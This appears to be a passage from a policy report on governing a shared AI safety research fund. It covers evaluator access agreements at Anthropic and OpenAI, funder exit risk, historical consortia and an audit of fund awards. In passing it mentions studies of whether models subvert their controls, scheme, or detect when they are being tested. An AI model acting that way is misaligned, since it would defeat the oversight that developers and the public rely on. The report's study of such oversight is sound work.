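METR had started work before the announcement. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time people working at Anthropic between August 12 and October 29. They interviewed Anthropic staff about fifteen times and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power and headcount. METR took no payment, although Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

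The team asked whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, a question that a developer worried about regulation might have avoided. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR also publicly disagreed with its host. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the risk of catastrophe from the models of July 2026 was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

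Readers can't check much of the reasoning, however. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic could redact any non-public information and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could disclose that evidence had been removed and say whether its conclusions depended on it, and it published a table of what it could and could not discuss. Readers are therefore in much the same position as the critics of the soot studies, who had to trust a team that had seen data they could not.

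Anthropic described its redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a sensible reason when one company pays for access. In a joint fund, the other developers would be co-funders, and each would be paying for research that its rivals could redact to keep it from learning too much.

Cotra, who works at METR, argues against this sort of secrecy in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). She thinks developers learn about each other's safety methods mainly from published work, because competitors find it socially and legally difficult to share details in private. Publishing the evidence also lets outside scientists judge whether an evaluator did a good job. She accepts that some redaction is unavoidable. By her reasoning, a joint fund should probably concentrate on questions whose evidence the firms can safely publish,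 but a firm can then keep a question off the agenda by classing the evidence as secret.

### OpenAI's assessors

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised similar access in September. On November 16 the company announced agreements with four organisations. Apollo Research, METR and Transluce will assess the safety of its models, and Goodfire will analyse their internal workings, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomes the choice of organisations but argues that their access falls short of Altman's promise. Transluce also states, in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

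Each organisation studies its own subject. METR, for example, will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results. METR can set its own priorities within that run, but the agreement determines which run it studies. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes four questions about whether models try to subvert the controls on them. The table compares the published terms.

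| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | About eleven weeks for the first assessment | Four months | Six weeks |
| Subject | How much AI speeds up Anthropic's research | Whether models subvert controls, and whether anyone would notice | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests work |
| Getting more access | Already similar to an employee's | Conversations with employees who are not pre-approved go through OpenAI | OpenAI decides on each request |
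| Redaction | Anthropic may remove non-public information | OpenAI may request removal of confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI may request removal of non-public information |
| What the evaluator cannot publish | Redacted evidence | What employees said, unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently | Any result about a model that OpenAI uses only internally |
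| What it can disclose about the limits | Whether its findings depended on redacted evidence | How redactions and refused confirmations limit its conclusions | Which requests OpenAI refused, and the effect |

OpenAI can also ask its assessors to delay publication. None of the three evaluators gave the company a general right to suppress an unwelcome conclusion, a clear improvement on June. But the ban on publishing results about internal models has the same effect as a veto agreed in advance. Transluce will be able to study at least one such model but can tell the public nothing about it, although the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the unredacted report. Transluce can also take disputes over access to that committee, an option most outside researchers lack.

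In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, criticised the access OpenAI gives assessors. She pointed out that none of them can read the company's internal messages, and that conversations with employees help evaluators find out what they have missed. These conversations matter most for the research agenda, since employees often know which question an outsider should ask. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such work, that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors, and that they can ask to speak to other employees.

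By early December, Apollo and OpenAI disagreed about the scope they had agreed. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, as saying that OpenAI had interpreted the scope as "one part of one model's training". OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Nightingale's researchers think the limits on access could prevent Apollo from reaching a definite finding.

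If Meinke is right, Apollo has lost most of its agenda, since three of its four questions concern what models do in tests and in daily use, or whether anyone could detect their reasoning. The dispute is only days old, and OpenAI may have a good answer. But although Apollo had a published list of questions and the right to complain in public, OpenAI still controlled the systems Apollo needed. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, a written scope gives an evaluator formal authority, but the company granting access keeps much of the real authority.

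### Getting the same terms from five firms

All these agreements are between an evaluator and a single firm, but METR has also worked with several rivals at once. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, each of which gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the model's raw chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering). According to METR's summary, METR wrote a private report for each company, which could approve or refuse the release of non-public evidence but could not edit the public report. METR said that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, it had left out nothing important to its conclusions.

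This shows that rivals will open their models to the same outsider if none of them can see the others' secrets. But joining the pilot was presumably voluntary. A jointly funded body would need terms that still apply when a firm dislikes a research question.

The founders should agree on the minimum access firms must give before anyone proposes a study. If the fund had to negotiate access for each project, every firm would in effect have a veto again. The minimum could include every model on sale, the internal model each firm relies on most, and enough testing records to show whether the firm already knew about a flaw. A firm that refused access would have to do so in writing, and the fund would publish the refusal under the firm's name. Otherwise a firm that refused would look better than four others whose bad results were published.

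Each firm should see only the draft passages about its own models, as in METR's pilot, because sending the full draft to all five would reveal what they wanted to protect. Publishing only a combined result offers limited protection. If the trick worked on 30% of attempts across the five models, with equal numbers of attempts on each, a firm whose own rate was 10% could work out that its rivals averaged 35%. The fund should probably name the firms anyway, since a customer choosing between chatbots needs to know which ones resist the trick.

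Somebody other than the firms should rule on disputed redactions. This person could be a lawyer whom the public funder and the firms choose together, much as EPA and the carmakers choose the Health Effects Institute's board. A firm would have to show that a passage revealed a trade secret or helped attackers. Showing that the passage might help a co-funder make its own model safer would not be enough.

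If each of five firms in a joint body could delay a paper for 90 days in turn, they could delay it for 450 days in total, longer than many models stay on sale. A single 90-day period, starting when the researchers report the flaw, gives every firm the same time to fix it. The referee could extend the period if a firm showed that it was close to a fix and that earlier publication would put users at risk.

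OpenAI can vet Transluce's staff for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest, and the members of a joint fund would want the same right. The fund should let a firm reject a researcher only for work on that firm's own systems. If one firm could bar a researcher from the whole fund, five firms could together exclude every researcher who had embarrassed any of them.

The fund would also have to keep each firm's confidential information separate within its own office. METR (2026) reports that it has six levels of confidentiality and restricts information about unreleased models to the researchers directly involved, who use code names. Separate teams cost money. If each firm needed as much work as METR's first assessment of Anthropic, assessing all five would take about 140 person-weeks, or roughly three years of one person's time, before anyone compared the results.

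METR says on its information page that it is funded by donations, and neither it nor Transluce took payment for these assessments. Anthropic holds that evaluators should not depend financially on the company they evaluate. A joint fund spreads that dependence over five companies, but this offers little protection if all five dislike a study. The evaluators' salaries should therefore come from the public or charitable part of the budget, and the firms' money could pay for computing and for grants on other subjects.

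Firms may refuse some of this, especially access to internal models. The fund can still do a useful version of the chatbot study on products already on sale if all five firms promise not to close researchers' accounts or sue them for testing in good faith. The firms would give up very little by making that promise, so the founders should ask for it first.

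## Planning for exit and renewal

Even if the five developers agree on fair votes, an independent advisory board and full access to their models, the fund might still avoid the chatbot study because one of the five could stop paying. A firm that decides each year whether to renew can block a topic without voting against it, because staff who know the firm dislikes the topic will avoid it rather than risk losing its money.

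### What a departure would cost

Suppose the fund spends $50 million a year and the largest firm contributes $20 million of it. The chatbot study would cost $2 million, and the staff think there is a one-in-ten chance that it would drive the firm away. Under annual renewal, the expected loss in the next year is a tenth of $20 million, or $2 million. The study's expected cost is therefore $4 million, or more if nobody replaces the firm the year after.

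Leaving can also damage the firm's reputation, because journalists would notice if it quit a month after the fund published an embarrassing result. Annual renewal makes the reason for leaving easier to hide, since the firm can wait for its next budget and blame costs. It can also stay and halve its payment, which attracts less attention.

The table compares annual renewal with two other arrangements, assuming that the firm decides to leave at the end of the first year.

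| Arrangement | What the firm pays at the start | Share of next year's budget it can withdraw | First year the fund loses money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual renewal | $20 million | 40% | Year 2 |
| Four-year commitment and two years' notice | $20 million | None | Year 5 |
| Endowment paid in advance | $500 million | None | Never |

A $500 million endowment would yield $20 million a year indefinitely if its investments returned 4% a year after inflation, but few companies would hand over that much. Paying four years of $20 million contributions in advance would take about $75.5 million at the same rate of return, but staff would start to worry about the next payment as the money ran down.

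A commitment with a notice period delays a firm's threat to withdraw but doesn't remove it. SEMATECH had these terms, and three members still left in 1992. But a delay of several years makes the threat much weaker. By year 5 the researchers would have published the chatbot study, the firms would probably have fixed the flaw, and the executive who was angry about the study might have moved on.

A fixed term without a notice period is riskier. If all five firms made four-year commitments on the same day, the whole $50 million would be in doubt during the fourth year, and staff would have good reason to avoid topics sensitive to any of them. The fund can reduce this problem by having the firms' terms end in different years.

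### Members who could leave one programme at a time

Members of the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC) could withdraw from part of its research and remain members. William Norris, the chairman of Control Data, started MCC in the early 1980s with most of the big American computer and chip companies except IBM. They wanted to catch up with Japan. MCC's members were its shareholders, and the IC2 Institute's *R&D Collaboration on Trial*, a summary of Gibson and Rogers's 1994 history of MCC, describes it as the first American research consortium to operate for profit.

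MCC ran separate long-range programmes in subjects such as computer architecture, software and chip design, and each shareholder chose which to pay for. Shareholders got a licence to the technology from the programmes they had joined, and only a general knowledge of the others. This seems fair, since an aircraft maker such as Boeing had little use for some of what a chipmaker wanted. But it made every programme depend on its own small group of sponsors.

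Suppose six companies equally split the cost of a long-range programme, which is $6 million a year. They value the work at $2 million, $1.8 million, $1.6 million, $1.3 million, $1.15 million and $0.9 million a year. The total is $8.75 million, so the programme is well worth its cost.

1. Each company pays $1 million, so the one that values the work at $0.9 million leaves.
2. The other five now pay $1.2 million each, and the company that values it at $1.15 million leaves.
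3. Four companies pay $1.5 million each, and the one that values it at $1.3 million leaves.
4. Three companies would have to pay $2 million each, which is too much for two of them. The last company will not pay $6 million alone, so the programme closes.

MCC could have shrunk a programme instead of raising everyone's fees, but a smaller programme would also have been worth less to the members who stayed. Long-range research is particularly vulnerable because its sponsors disagree most about what it is worth. A company that needs something it can sell in two years will leave first, and managers who want to keep that company will offer quicker results.

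According to Washington Technology's *He Built It, But They Didn't Come* (1994), MCC's shareholders began seriously questioning their returns in 1987 and 1988, and companies' support was falling by 1990. That year MCC appointed Craig Fields, a former director of DARPA, as chairman. Tech Monitor's *America's flagship pre-competitive research co-operative returns to its roots* reports that under Fields, MCC decided it already had good technology and shifted its emphasis from long-range research to getting that technology to market. MCC later announced a return to joint research.

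The change did not bring the companies back. By 1994 their support had fallen to less than half its peak of more than $60 million a year, while government funding had grown from nothing to more than $10 million, roughly a quarter or more of the combined total. Public money can keep a consortium running, but a new funder has its own priorities, and members who don't share them have another reason to leave. Fields announced his resignation in March 1994.

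The way members paid was probably only part of the problem. Texas Monthly's *Is MCC Obsolete* describes a lawsuit over trade secrets and libel in which a jury ordered MCC to pay a small chip company $26.75 million. MCC's lawyer said the award would bankrupt the consortium, and the two sides later settled for an undisclosed sum. Japan also looked less threatening by then, which weakened the original reason for joining. MCC's early members would probably have questioned their returns under any funding formula, but with one common budget they could not have dropped the slowest research and kept the rest.

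An AI fund with separate programmes would have the same weakness. If one programme tested defences and another looked for flaws, a firm could drop out of the second and still appear on the list of members. This would attract much less notice than leaving the fund, but the chatbot study would still lose its funding.

### Half the seats at the Partnership on AI

The Partnership on AI, a charity founded in 2016, brings together technology companies and civil society groups to do research and write guidance on AI. Like the AI Safety Fund, it has to work out how to accept companies' money without letting them set its agenda, though unlike the fund it doesn't give out grants.

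Partnership on AI's *Transparency and Governance* sets out several safeguards. The bylaws require equal numbers of directors from companies and non-profit organisations. Originally, six non-profit directors served alongside representatives of Amazon, Apple, Facebook, IBM, Microsoft, and Google and DeepMind, which shared a seat. The directors approve the overall research strategy but do not decide the content of individual projects. Companies cannot earmark their main contributions.

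The founding companies gave multi-year grants, but companies that join now contribute annually. The Partnership is therefore well protected against a company that wants to choose a project, but less so against one that might not pay next year.

Access Now, an international digital rights group, left the Partnership in October 2020 after about a year as a member. In its resignation letter, it complained that civil society had an "increasingly smaller role" in the Partnership. It had not found that the Partnership changed member companies' attitudes or got them to consult civil society systematically. It also wanted an outright ban on facial recognition and other technologies that allow mass surveillance, and saw no prospect of the Partnership's work matching that position.

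The Partnership had published educational material on facial recognition but had taken no view on whether anyone should use it. Two of its members, Amazon and Microsoft, were among the best-known sellers of the technology. Terah Lyons, who ran the Partnership, replied in VentureBeat's *Access Now resigns from Partnership on AI due to lack of change* (2020) that the Partnership decided case by case where it could have the most impact. She argued that changing companies took time and that it had only been running programmes for two years. As evidence of progress, she pointed to Facebook and Microsoft taking part in a contest to detect deepfakes (realistic faked videos and images). She declined to name the companies that had changed their behaviour on fairness and transparency.

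There is no evidence that any company threatened to leave over facial recognition, and the members disagreed so much that staff might have stayed neutral anyway. The Partnership had also taken a firm line before, when it opposed using algorithms to judge whether defendants should go free before trial. But although companies and nonprofits had equal seats, companies could put more pressure on the Partnership by threatening to leave. Access Now's departure lost the Partnership a critic and brought some bad publicity, while Amazon's would also have lost it money.

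Other rights groups may have left since. VentureBeat named Amnesty International, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and Human Rights Watch as members in 2020, but Partnership on AI's *PAI annual report 2025* (2026) does not list them as partners. It still lists the American Civil Liberties Union. It also lists Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, but not Anthropic. The reasons for the absences are not public, and groups leave such bodies for many ordinary reasons, including lack of staff time.

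The Partnership's finances show how useful savings can be. It spent more than it received every year from 2019 to 2023, according to ProPublica's *Partnership On Ai To Benefit People And Society*.

| Year | Income | Spending | Net assets at the end of the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | $10.2 million | $3.0 million | $13.9 million |
| 2019 | $6.1 million | $7.2 million | $12.8 million |
| 2020 | $7.7 million | $8.5 million | $12.0 million |
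| 2021 | $6.0 million | $8.5 million | $9.6 million |
| 2022 | $6.6 million | $8.0 million | $8.1 million |
| 2023 | $6.5 million | $8.0 million | $6.6 million |
| 2024 | $9.0 million | $8.4 million | $7.2 million |

In 2021 the Partnership's income fell by more than a fifth, while its spending hardly changed. Charities often record a multi-year grant as income when the donor promises it, so the early figures exaggerate both how much money was arriving and how sharply it then fell. Even so, the early grants let the Partnership operate for five years without balancing its books. By the end of 2024 it had net assets worth about ten months of spending, though it may not be free to spend all of that.

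Partnership on AI now depends less on the big technology companies for its leadership. In 2026 it announced that Jatin Aythora of the BBC had replaced an Apple executive as chair of the board, with vice-chairs from the bank Capital One and the non-profit side. In October 2025 it also set up a council of outside experts to advise on the quality and independence of its work. These changes are sensible, but they leave the annual contributions in place. Companies provided 53% of the Partnership's revenue in 2025, and philanthropy provided the other 47%.

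### Britain's levy on gambling companies

Britain has gone further by legally requiring rival companies to pay. The Gambling Commission used to require every licensed operator to donate each year to organisations that addressed gambling harm through research, education or treatment. The rule set no amount, and according to *Government confirms compulsory levy for gambling operators* in Drink and Drugs News, some companies gave as little as £1 a year. A large share of the research money passed through charities, notably GambleAware.

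The system encouraged free riding and damaged trust in the results. In the UK government's *Government response to the consultation on the structure, distribution and governance* (2024), ministers concluded that many operators did not pay their fair share and reported a perception that the industry inappropriately influenced where the money went. Will Prochaska of the Coalition to End Gambling Ads argued that the industry was much more comfortable with studies of gamblers' own weaknesses, such as existing mental health conditions, than with studies of its products and advertising.

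The compulsory levy began on 6 April 2025. According to the UK government's *Statutory gambling levy*, the rates vary by type of business and mostly apply to gross gambling yield, roughly what an operator keeps after paying out winnings.

| Type of business | Levy rate |
|---|---|
| Online operators and gambling software companies | 1.1% |
| Casinos and betting shops | 0.5% |
| Bingo halls, adult arcades and bookmakers at racecourses | 0.2% |
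| Family arcades, pool betting and gambling machine makers | 0.1% |

An online operator with a yield of £500 million now pays £5.5 million a year, and a chain of betting shops with the same yield pays £2.5 million. Ministers expected to raise £90 million to £100 million, but the first year brought in just under £120 million. Half of the money goes to treatment, 30% to prevention and 20% to research. Most of the research money goes to UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public funder of British science, and the Gambling Commission spends a small part on regulatory questions.

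The research share came to £22.1 million for 2025–26, according to UKRI's *UK’s largest independent gambling harms research centre launches*. It has paid for 32 rapid reviews of existing evidence, 19 research partnerships, four policy fellows and a research centre that opened in May 2026. The University of Glasgow leads the centre with King's College London and the universities of Sheffield and Swansea. UKRI bars companies that pay the levy from receiving its gambling research money.

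The levy removes the exit threat almost completely, because an operator that dislikes a study can't stop paying unless it stops offering gambling in Britain. It did not settle the argument over the research agenda. Times Higher Education's *Gambling research ‘at risk of going backwards’ despite new levy* (2025) reports that UKRI's first call for a research centre required applicants to form partnerships outside universities and included "industry" among the possible partners. Prochaska thought the themes and the original conflict-of-interest policy "could have been written by the gambling industry".

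UKRI changed the call seven times in under two months. It explained that "industry" meant any commercial business, that applicants did not have to work with gambling companies, and that it would allow such contact only when a study needed it. It also promised research on individual and structural causes of harm. The partnerships it later funded include work on the "structural drivers of gambling harm", so either the critics' fears about the themes were at least partly wrong or their complaints worked.

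People can also carry the old system's habits into the new one. Rebecca Cassidy, an anthropologist at Goldsmiths who had called for a levy in 2014, wanted researchers to wait five years after taking industry money before they could apply. John McAlaney, a psychologist at Bournemouth University, replied that a ban would exclude almost every established gambling researcher, because they had received money from GambleAware. McAlaney's point is stronger in the short run, because a new programme needs people who know the subject. But it should be able to attract new researchers within a few years, and a waiting period would then do less damage.

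The levy also gives ministers a veto that they did not have over the voluntary donations. By law, the Culture Secretary and the Treasury must both consent to how the money is spent (UK government, *Gambling Levy Programme Board*, 2025). The Treasury collects gambling duties, so it has some interest in the industry's success. The government plans to review the levy by 2030, including the 20% share for research. Companies that cannot leave the levy can still lobby at that point for a smaller research share.

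### Options for a shared AI fund

None of these arrangements is enough alone, because a firm may leave, an administrator may close or a government may change its plans.

| Option | Main benefit | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Notice period | Staff know the next two years' budget | The fund may have to sue a member that stops paying |
| Money paid in advance | Nobody can withdraw it over an unwelcome study | Firms will resist paying large sums early, and a badly designed fund gets the money anyway |
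| Cap on dependence | No single departure can ruin the fund | The fund may have to turn money away |
| Legal levy | Firms cannot leave or free ride | It needs a law, and ministers gain influence |
| Named successor | The money stays in independent hands if the administrator closes | It does nothing if the funders leave |

A firm should have to give two years' notice before leaving the fund or cutting its payment. If the rule covered only leaving, a firm could avoid it by reducing its contribution to $1 and remaining a member. A departing firm should also give its reasons in writing, for the fund to publish. The reasons could still be misleading, but the firm's employees and the other members could then contradict them.

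**Money paid in advance** could be a deposit that covers the notice period. In the $50 million fund, the five firms would deposit $100 million in total, including $40 million from the largest, with a trustee who works for none of them. The fund would draw on a firm's deposit only if the firm missed a payment, and would return the rest once the firm had completed its notice period. A deposit is much cheaper than an endowment and avoids a lawsuit. Small developers may not have the cash, so the fund could accept a bank guarantee instead from firms paying less than, say, $2 million a year.

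To protect research projects when a firm leaves, the fund should set aside all three years' money when it awards a three-year grant. A firm's departure would then reduce the number of new grants but could not end the chatbot study halfway through. This leaves less for new projects in the first year or two, but researchers will be more willing to hire people for a project that cannot lose its funding.

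American tax law already caps a charity's dependence on large donors, but the caps are loose. Under the test that the Partnership on AI uses, a public charity should normally get at least a third of its support from the public. Gifts from any one company or private foundation count towards that third only up to 2% of total support over five years. Partnership on AI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2026) shows that $15.0 million of the $33.3 million it received in gifts between 2020 and 2024 was above that limit. Its public support was still 52%, well above a third. But a charity could pass even if one company provided two thirds of its money, so an AI fund needs its own rule.

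A strict cap on each firm's share can cost a fund a lot of money. If the largest firm in the $50 million fund could provide no more than 20% of the budget, and the others still paid $30 million, it could give only $7.5 million, and the budget would fall to $37.5 million. The fund could instead accept the firm's full $20 million, spend $7.5 million of it and save the rest. After one year, those savings could cover the firm's share of spending for 20 months if it left. Staff would have much less reason to fear its departure, and the firm would still be paying its share of the cost. The Partnership on AI relied on savings of this kind when its funding was low, though it had not built them up for that purpose.

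**A legal levy** would not need a high rate. The five developers in the earlier comparison of cost formulas together earned $100 billion from AI, so a rate of 0.05% would raise $50 million a year. At the British rate for online gambling, they would pay $1.1 billion. But a levy may take a long time to introduce. Parliament gave ministers the power to impose a gambling levy in 2005, and they first used it twenty years later. A self-regulatory body like FINRA could charge compulsory fees sooner, but only if the government required developers to join.

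A levy would also do less for AI research than for gambling research, because a developer could pay it and still refuse researchers access to its unreleased models. The law would have to require access as well as money. Otherwise, forcing firms to pay might make them less cooperative. Founders should therefore start with a voluntary fund under binding contracts, and support a levy later if developers stay out or leave.

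Naming a successor in advance costs almost nothing. When Meridian closed, the AI Safety Fund passed to its funders' own association. To avoid this, the founding agreement should name a second administrator that gets no other money from the member firms. The agreement should also specify who transfers the grants, records and remaining money, and how quickly. The successor should confirm every year that it is still willing to take over. If it withdraws, the independent board members should choose a replacement, so that the firms don't choose their own administrator.

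The agreement should also cover the case where a fund runs normally but has no next round, as happened to the Alignment Project. The administrator could announce at least a year ahead whether it will accept new applications, and publish the reason if it will not. Researchers could then plan their work, and anyone who suspected that a funder had lost interest because of a particular study could check that suspicion against the date and the stated reason.

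## Testing who controls the agenda

Outsiders can't sit in on a fund's decisions, but they can compare the research it has supported with the research it might have supported. For a small fund, one person could do most of this comparison in a few weeks from public documents.

### The procedure

1. Collect the fund's calls, its awards and whatever is known about the topics it rejected. If the rejected proposals are secret, the auditor can look for topics that appeared in one call and disappeared from the next. A British citizen can also send a freedom of information request to the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which belongs to a government department, but not to the Frontier Model Forum, a private association.
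2. Code each award by hazard, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons.
3. Code each award by whom an unwelcome answer would hurt: nobody except the researchers, one developer, or every developer.
4. Compare the results with a list of priorities that the funders did not write.
5. Look for changes after a funder joined or left, or after the administrator or the rules changed.
6. Interview researchers who work on a neglected topic and never applied.

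The auditor should choose the categories before reading the awards, because it is easy to invent a category afterward that makes a fund look bad. Two people should code the awards separately and publish the cases they disagreed on.

Coding grants by hazard alone would miss differences in the type of research funded. A fund could make ten grants on jailbreaks, all for building defences, and still leave the chatbot study unfunded. *The Science for Profit Model* describes the same practice in other industries, where companies fund research that may be methodologically sound but is "guaranteed to produce 'safe' outcomes" because of its focus.

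Changes over time are hard to interpret in a small fund. Suppose that before a large firm joined, six of twelve awards funded work that could have embarrassed every developer, and afterwards only two of twelve did. If the firm had no effect, a fall at least that large would still happen by chance about one time in ten. The auditor therefore needs several rounds of awards, or a similar fund that the firm did not join. If both funds dropped such work in the same year, researchers had probably lost interest in it.

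Researchers may not notice what has influenced them, as *Whose shoulders is health research standing on* points out, so an auditor interviewing them should ask about events instead of impressions: whom they spoke to, what the fund's staff told them, and whether the study needed access that only a funder could give. Interviews can uncover things that documents don't record, which is why *The 'snowball effect'* relies on researchers' own accounts of how they came to take money from the alcohol industry. Twelve interviews would find at least one deterred researcher 99% of the time if a third of researchers had been deterred, but only 72% of the time if a tenth had been.

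### Evidence from health research

The best evidence that sponsors change the choice of topics comes from health. For a 2018 scoping review, a survey of existing research on a question, Alice Fabbri and colleagues searched three databases for studies of corporate influence on research agendas in any field and found 36. According to the University of Sydney (2018), 19 of these showed that industry tends to favour questions about products, processes or activities that companies can sell. This count of studies doesn't measure how far the topics moved.

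Fabbri's group also looked at research projects that the food industry had sponsored. About 40% concerned lack of physical activity and 10% concerned highly processed food, according to *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise*. The difference may reflect the sponsors' influence on the choice of topics, but inactivity does make people ill, so an auditor would want the same percentages for projects with other sponsors.

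In *Study sponsorship and the nutrition research agenda*, Fabbri, Chartres and Bero coded 121 long-term studies of nutrition and obesity by topic and funder. They could do this because 95% of the studies disclosed their funders.

*How food companies shape the nutrition research agenda* (Cambridge University Press) argues that the public health community must question the public value of research that suits the food companies funding it, even if it may be self-evident that companies fund such research. The question matters more for a joint safety fund, which seeks credit for research that is supposed to serve the public.

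Some studies of partnerships between universities and companies found that academic agendas shifted towards private needs, while others found no significant shift. An auditor should expect some funds where the companies' money made little difference to the research agenda.

### What AI companies publish about safety

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, by Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), is the closest equivalent for AI. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, written at five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. They used a language model to pick out 1,178 papers on safety and reliability and sort them into eight categories. They then searched all the titles and abstracts for keywords on risks that arise once people use a product. If half of a paper's authors worked at a company,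 the company got credit for half a paper.

Company safety research concentrated on alignment and on testing models before release. Strauss and colleagues found that only 4% of company papers dealt with the high-risk uses and harms they searched for, compared with 6% of university papers. They blame commercial incentives and a preoccupation with existential risk, which directs attention to the model itself.

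The table converts their counts into rates, because the universities published more than twice as many papers overall.

| Subject | Company papers | University papers | Per 1,000 company papers | Per 1,000 university papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 9 | 53 | 5.9 | 14.8 |
| Misinformation | 8 | 53 | 5.2 | 14.8 |
| Finance | 9 | 36 | 5.9 | 10.1 |
| Accuracy, including invented facts | 24 | 28 | 15.7 | 7.8 |
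| Disclosure and auditing | 7 | 15 | 4.6 | 4.2 |
| Persuasion, flattery and addiction | 6 | 16 | 3.9 | 4.5 |
| Advertising, hiring and other commercial uses | 5 | 16 | 3.3 | 4.5 |
| Copyright | 2 | 3 | 1.3 | 0.8 |

The companies publish on medicine and misinformation at a much lower rate than universities, and on finance at a somewhat lower rate. They publish on accuracy at twice the universities' rate, probably because customers complain when a chatbot makes things up. In the other four rows, the rates are close or the numbers are too small to support a conclusion. Universities neglected persuasion and addiction about as much as the companies did, so commercial pressure can't fully explain the neglect. The companies also devoted a larger share of their generative AI papers to safety and reliability, 16% compared with 12% for universities.

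Comparisons like this can't show whether a firm is avoiding a topic or leaving it to people who can study it better. A developer can train a large model twice to see what changes, which a university can't afford, while a university with a teaching hospital can watch how doctors use a chatbot. Published papers are also an incomplete record of what companies study. Google DeepMind's output fell steeply between 2023 and 2024, and Strauss and colleagues mention that the company may have held papers back for competitive reasons.

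They disclose their own funders, including the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, which also gave money to the AI Safety Fund. An auditor should record such ties on both sides, though this one is no reason to doubt the counts.

*Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* lists safety teams and published agendas by organisation, including thirteen teams at Anthropic that range from interpretability to societal impacts. An auditor who finds a topic that a joint fund doesn't cover can use the review to check whether the funders already study it in-house. A list of teams can't show how much each one spends or what it has decided not to publish.

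### Coding the two AI safety funds

The AI Safety Fund and the Alignment Project are useful to compare because the companies' own association now manages the first and a government agency runs the second. The coding below puts an award under "every developer" if the project measures existing models or tests a safety method that developers rely on, and under "nobody" if it builds a new tool or theory, because a failed tool or theory would disappoint only the researchers.

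In late 2025, the Frontier Model Forum announced the eleven awards in the AI Safety Fund's second round, listing a winner and a title for each. The coding excludes the first round, which had no open competition.

| AI Safety Fund award | Hazard | Whom an unwelcome answer would hurt |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research: monitors for agents that scheme | Misalignment | Nobody |
| California Institute of Technology: detecting biological threats | Biological weapons | Nobody |
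| Faculty AI: automated red-teaming for biosecurity | Biological weapons | Every developer |
| SecureBio: agents' ability to carry out tasks that enable large-scale harm | Biological weapons | Every developer |
| Morgan State University: cybersecurity work with and without AI tools | Cyberattacks | Every developer |
| Nemesys Insights: benchmark and study of how much AI helps people, apparently on industrial control systems | Cyberattacks | Every developer |
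| University of Illinois: cybersecurity risks of agents that use computers | Cyberattacks | Every developer |
| FAR.AI: the gap between safety and adversaries | Attacks on safeguards | Every developer |
| Institute for Decentralized AI: oversight of networks of agents | Many agents interacting | Nobody |
| University of Toronto: sanctions among groups of agents | Many agents interacting | Nobody |
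| FutureHouse: benchmarks for AI-designed experiments | None named | Every developer |

The coding covers ten of the Alignment Project's sixty awards. The UK AI Security Institute described three of them to illustrate the range of the portfolio. CIFAR, a Canadian research institute that helped fund the project, described four more in *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026). Descriptions of the other three come from Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees* and ELLIS Institute Tübingen's *ELLIS Institute PIs supported by UK government to research AI safety* (2026).

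| Alignment Project award | Hazard | Whom an unwelcome answer would hurt |
|---|---|---|
| LawZero: a "safe-by-design" system called Scientist AI | Misalignment | Nobody |
| Dirk Bergemann, Stephen Morris and colleagues: incentives and information as means of control | Misalignment | Nobody |
| Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli: more predictable training | Misalignment | Nobody |
| Ben Van Roy: a mathematical model of misalignment | Misalignment | Nobody |
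| John Duchi, Ramesh Johari and Van Roy: data that reflect honest human preferences | Misalignment | Nobody |
| Linglong Kong: whether corrective training can be trusted | Misalignment | Every developer |
| ELLIS Institute Tübingen: models that detect when someone is testing them | Misalignment | Every developer |
| Bei Jiang: estimating rare failures such as jailbreaks | Attacks on safeguards | Every developer |
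| Zhijing Jin: game-theoretic guarantees for groups of agents | Many agents interacting | Nobody |
| Yonatan Kahn: simulated physics data for studying how models learn | None named | Nobody |

| Code | AI Safety Fund (all 11 of the second round) | Alignment Project (10 of 60) |
|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | 3 | 0 |
| Cyberattacks | 3 | 0 |
| Misalignment | 1 | 7 |
| Attacks on safeguards | 1 | 1 |
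| Many agents interacting | 2 | 1 |
| None named | 1 | 1 |
| *Could hurt every developer* | 7 | 3 |
| *Could hurt one developer* | 0 | 0 |
| *Could hurt nobody* | 4 | 7 |

If company control kept out research that could hurt developers, the companies' fund should have a smaller share of such awards than the Alignment Project. Its share is larger, at seven of eleven awards against three of ten. This is weak evidence, though, because a gap at least this large in either direction would appear about one time in five if both funds had drawn their awards from the same mix. The ten Alignment Project awards are also not a random sample, because institutions choose what to announce, so an auditor should code all sixty.

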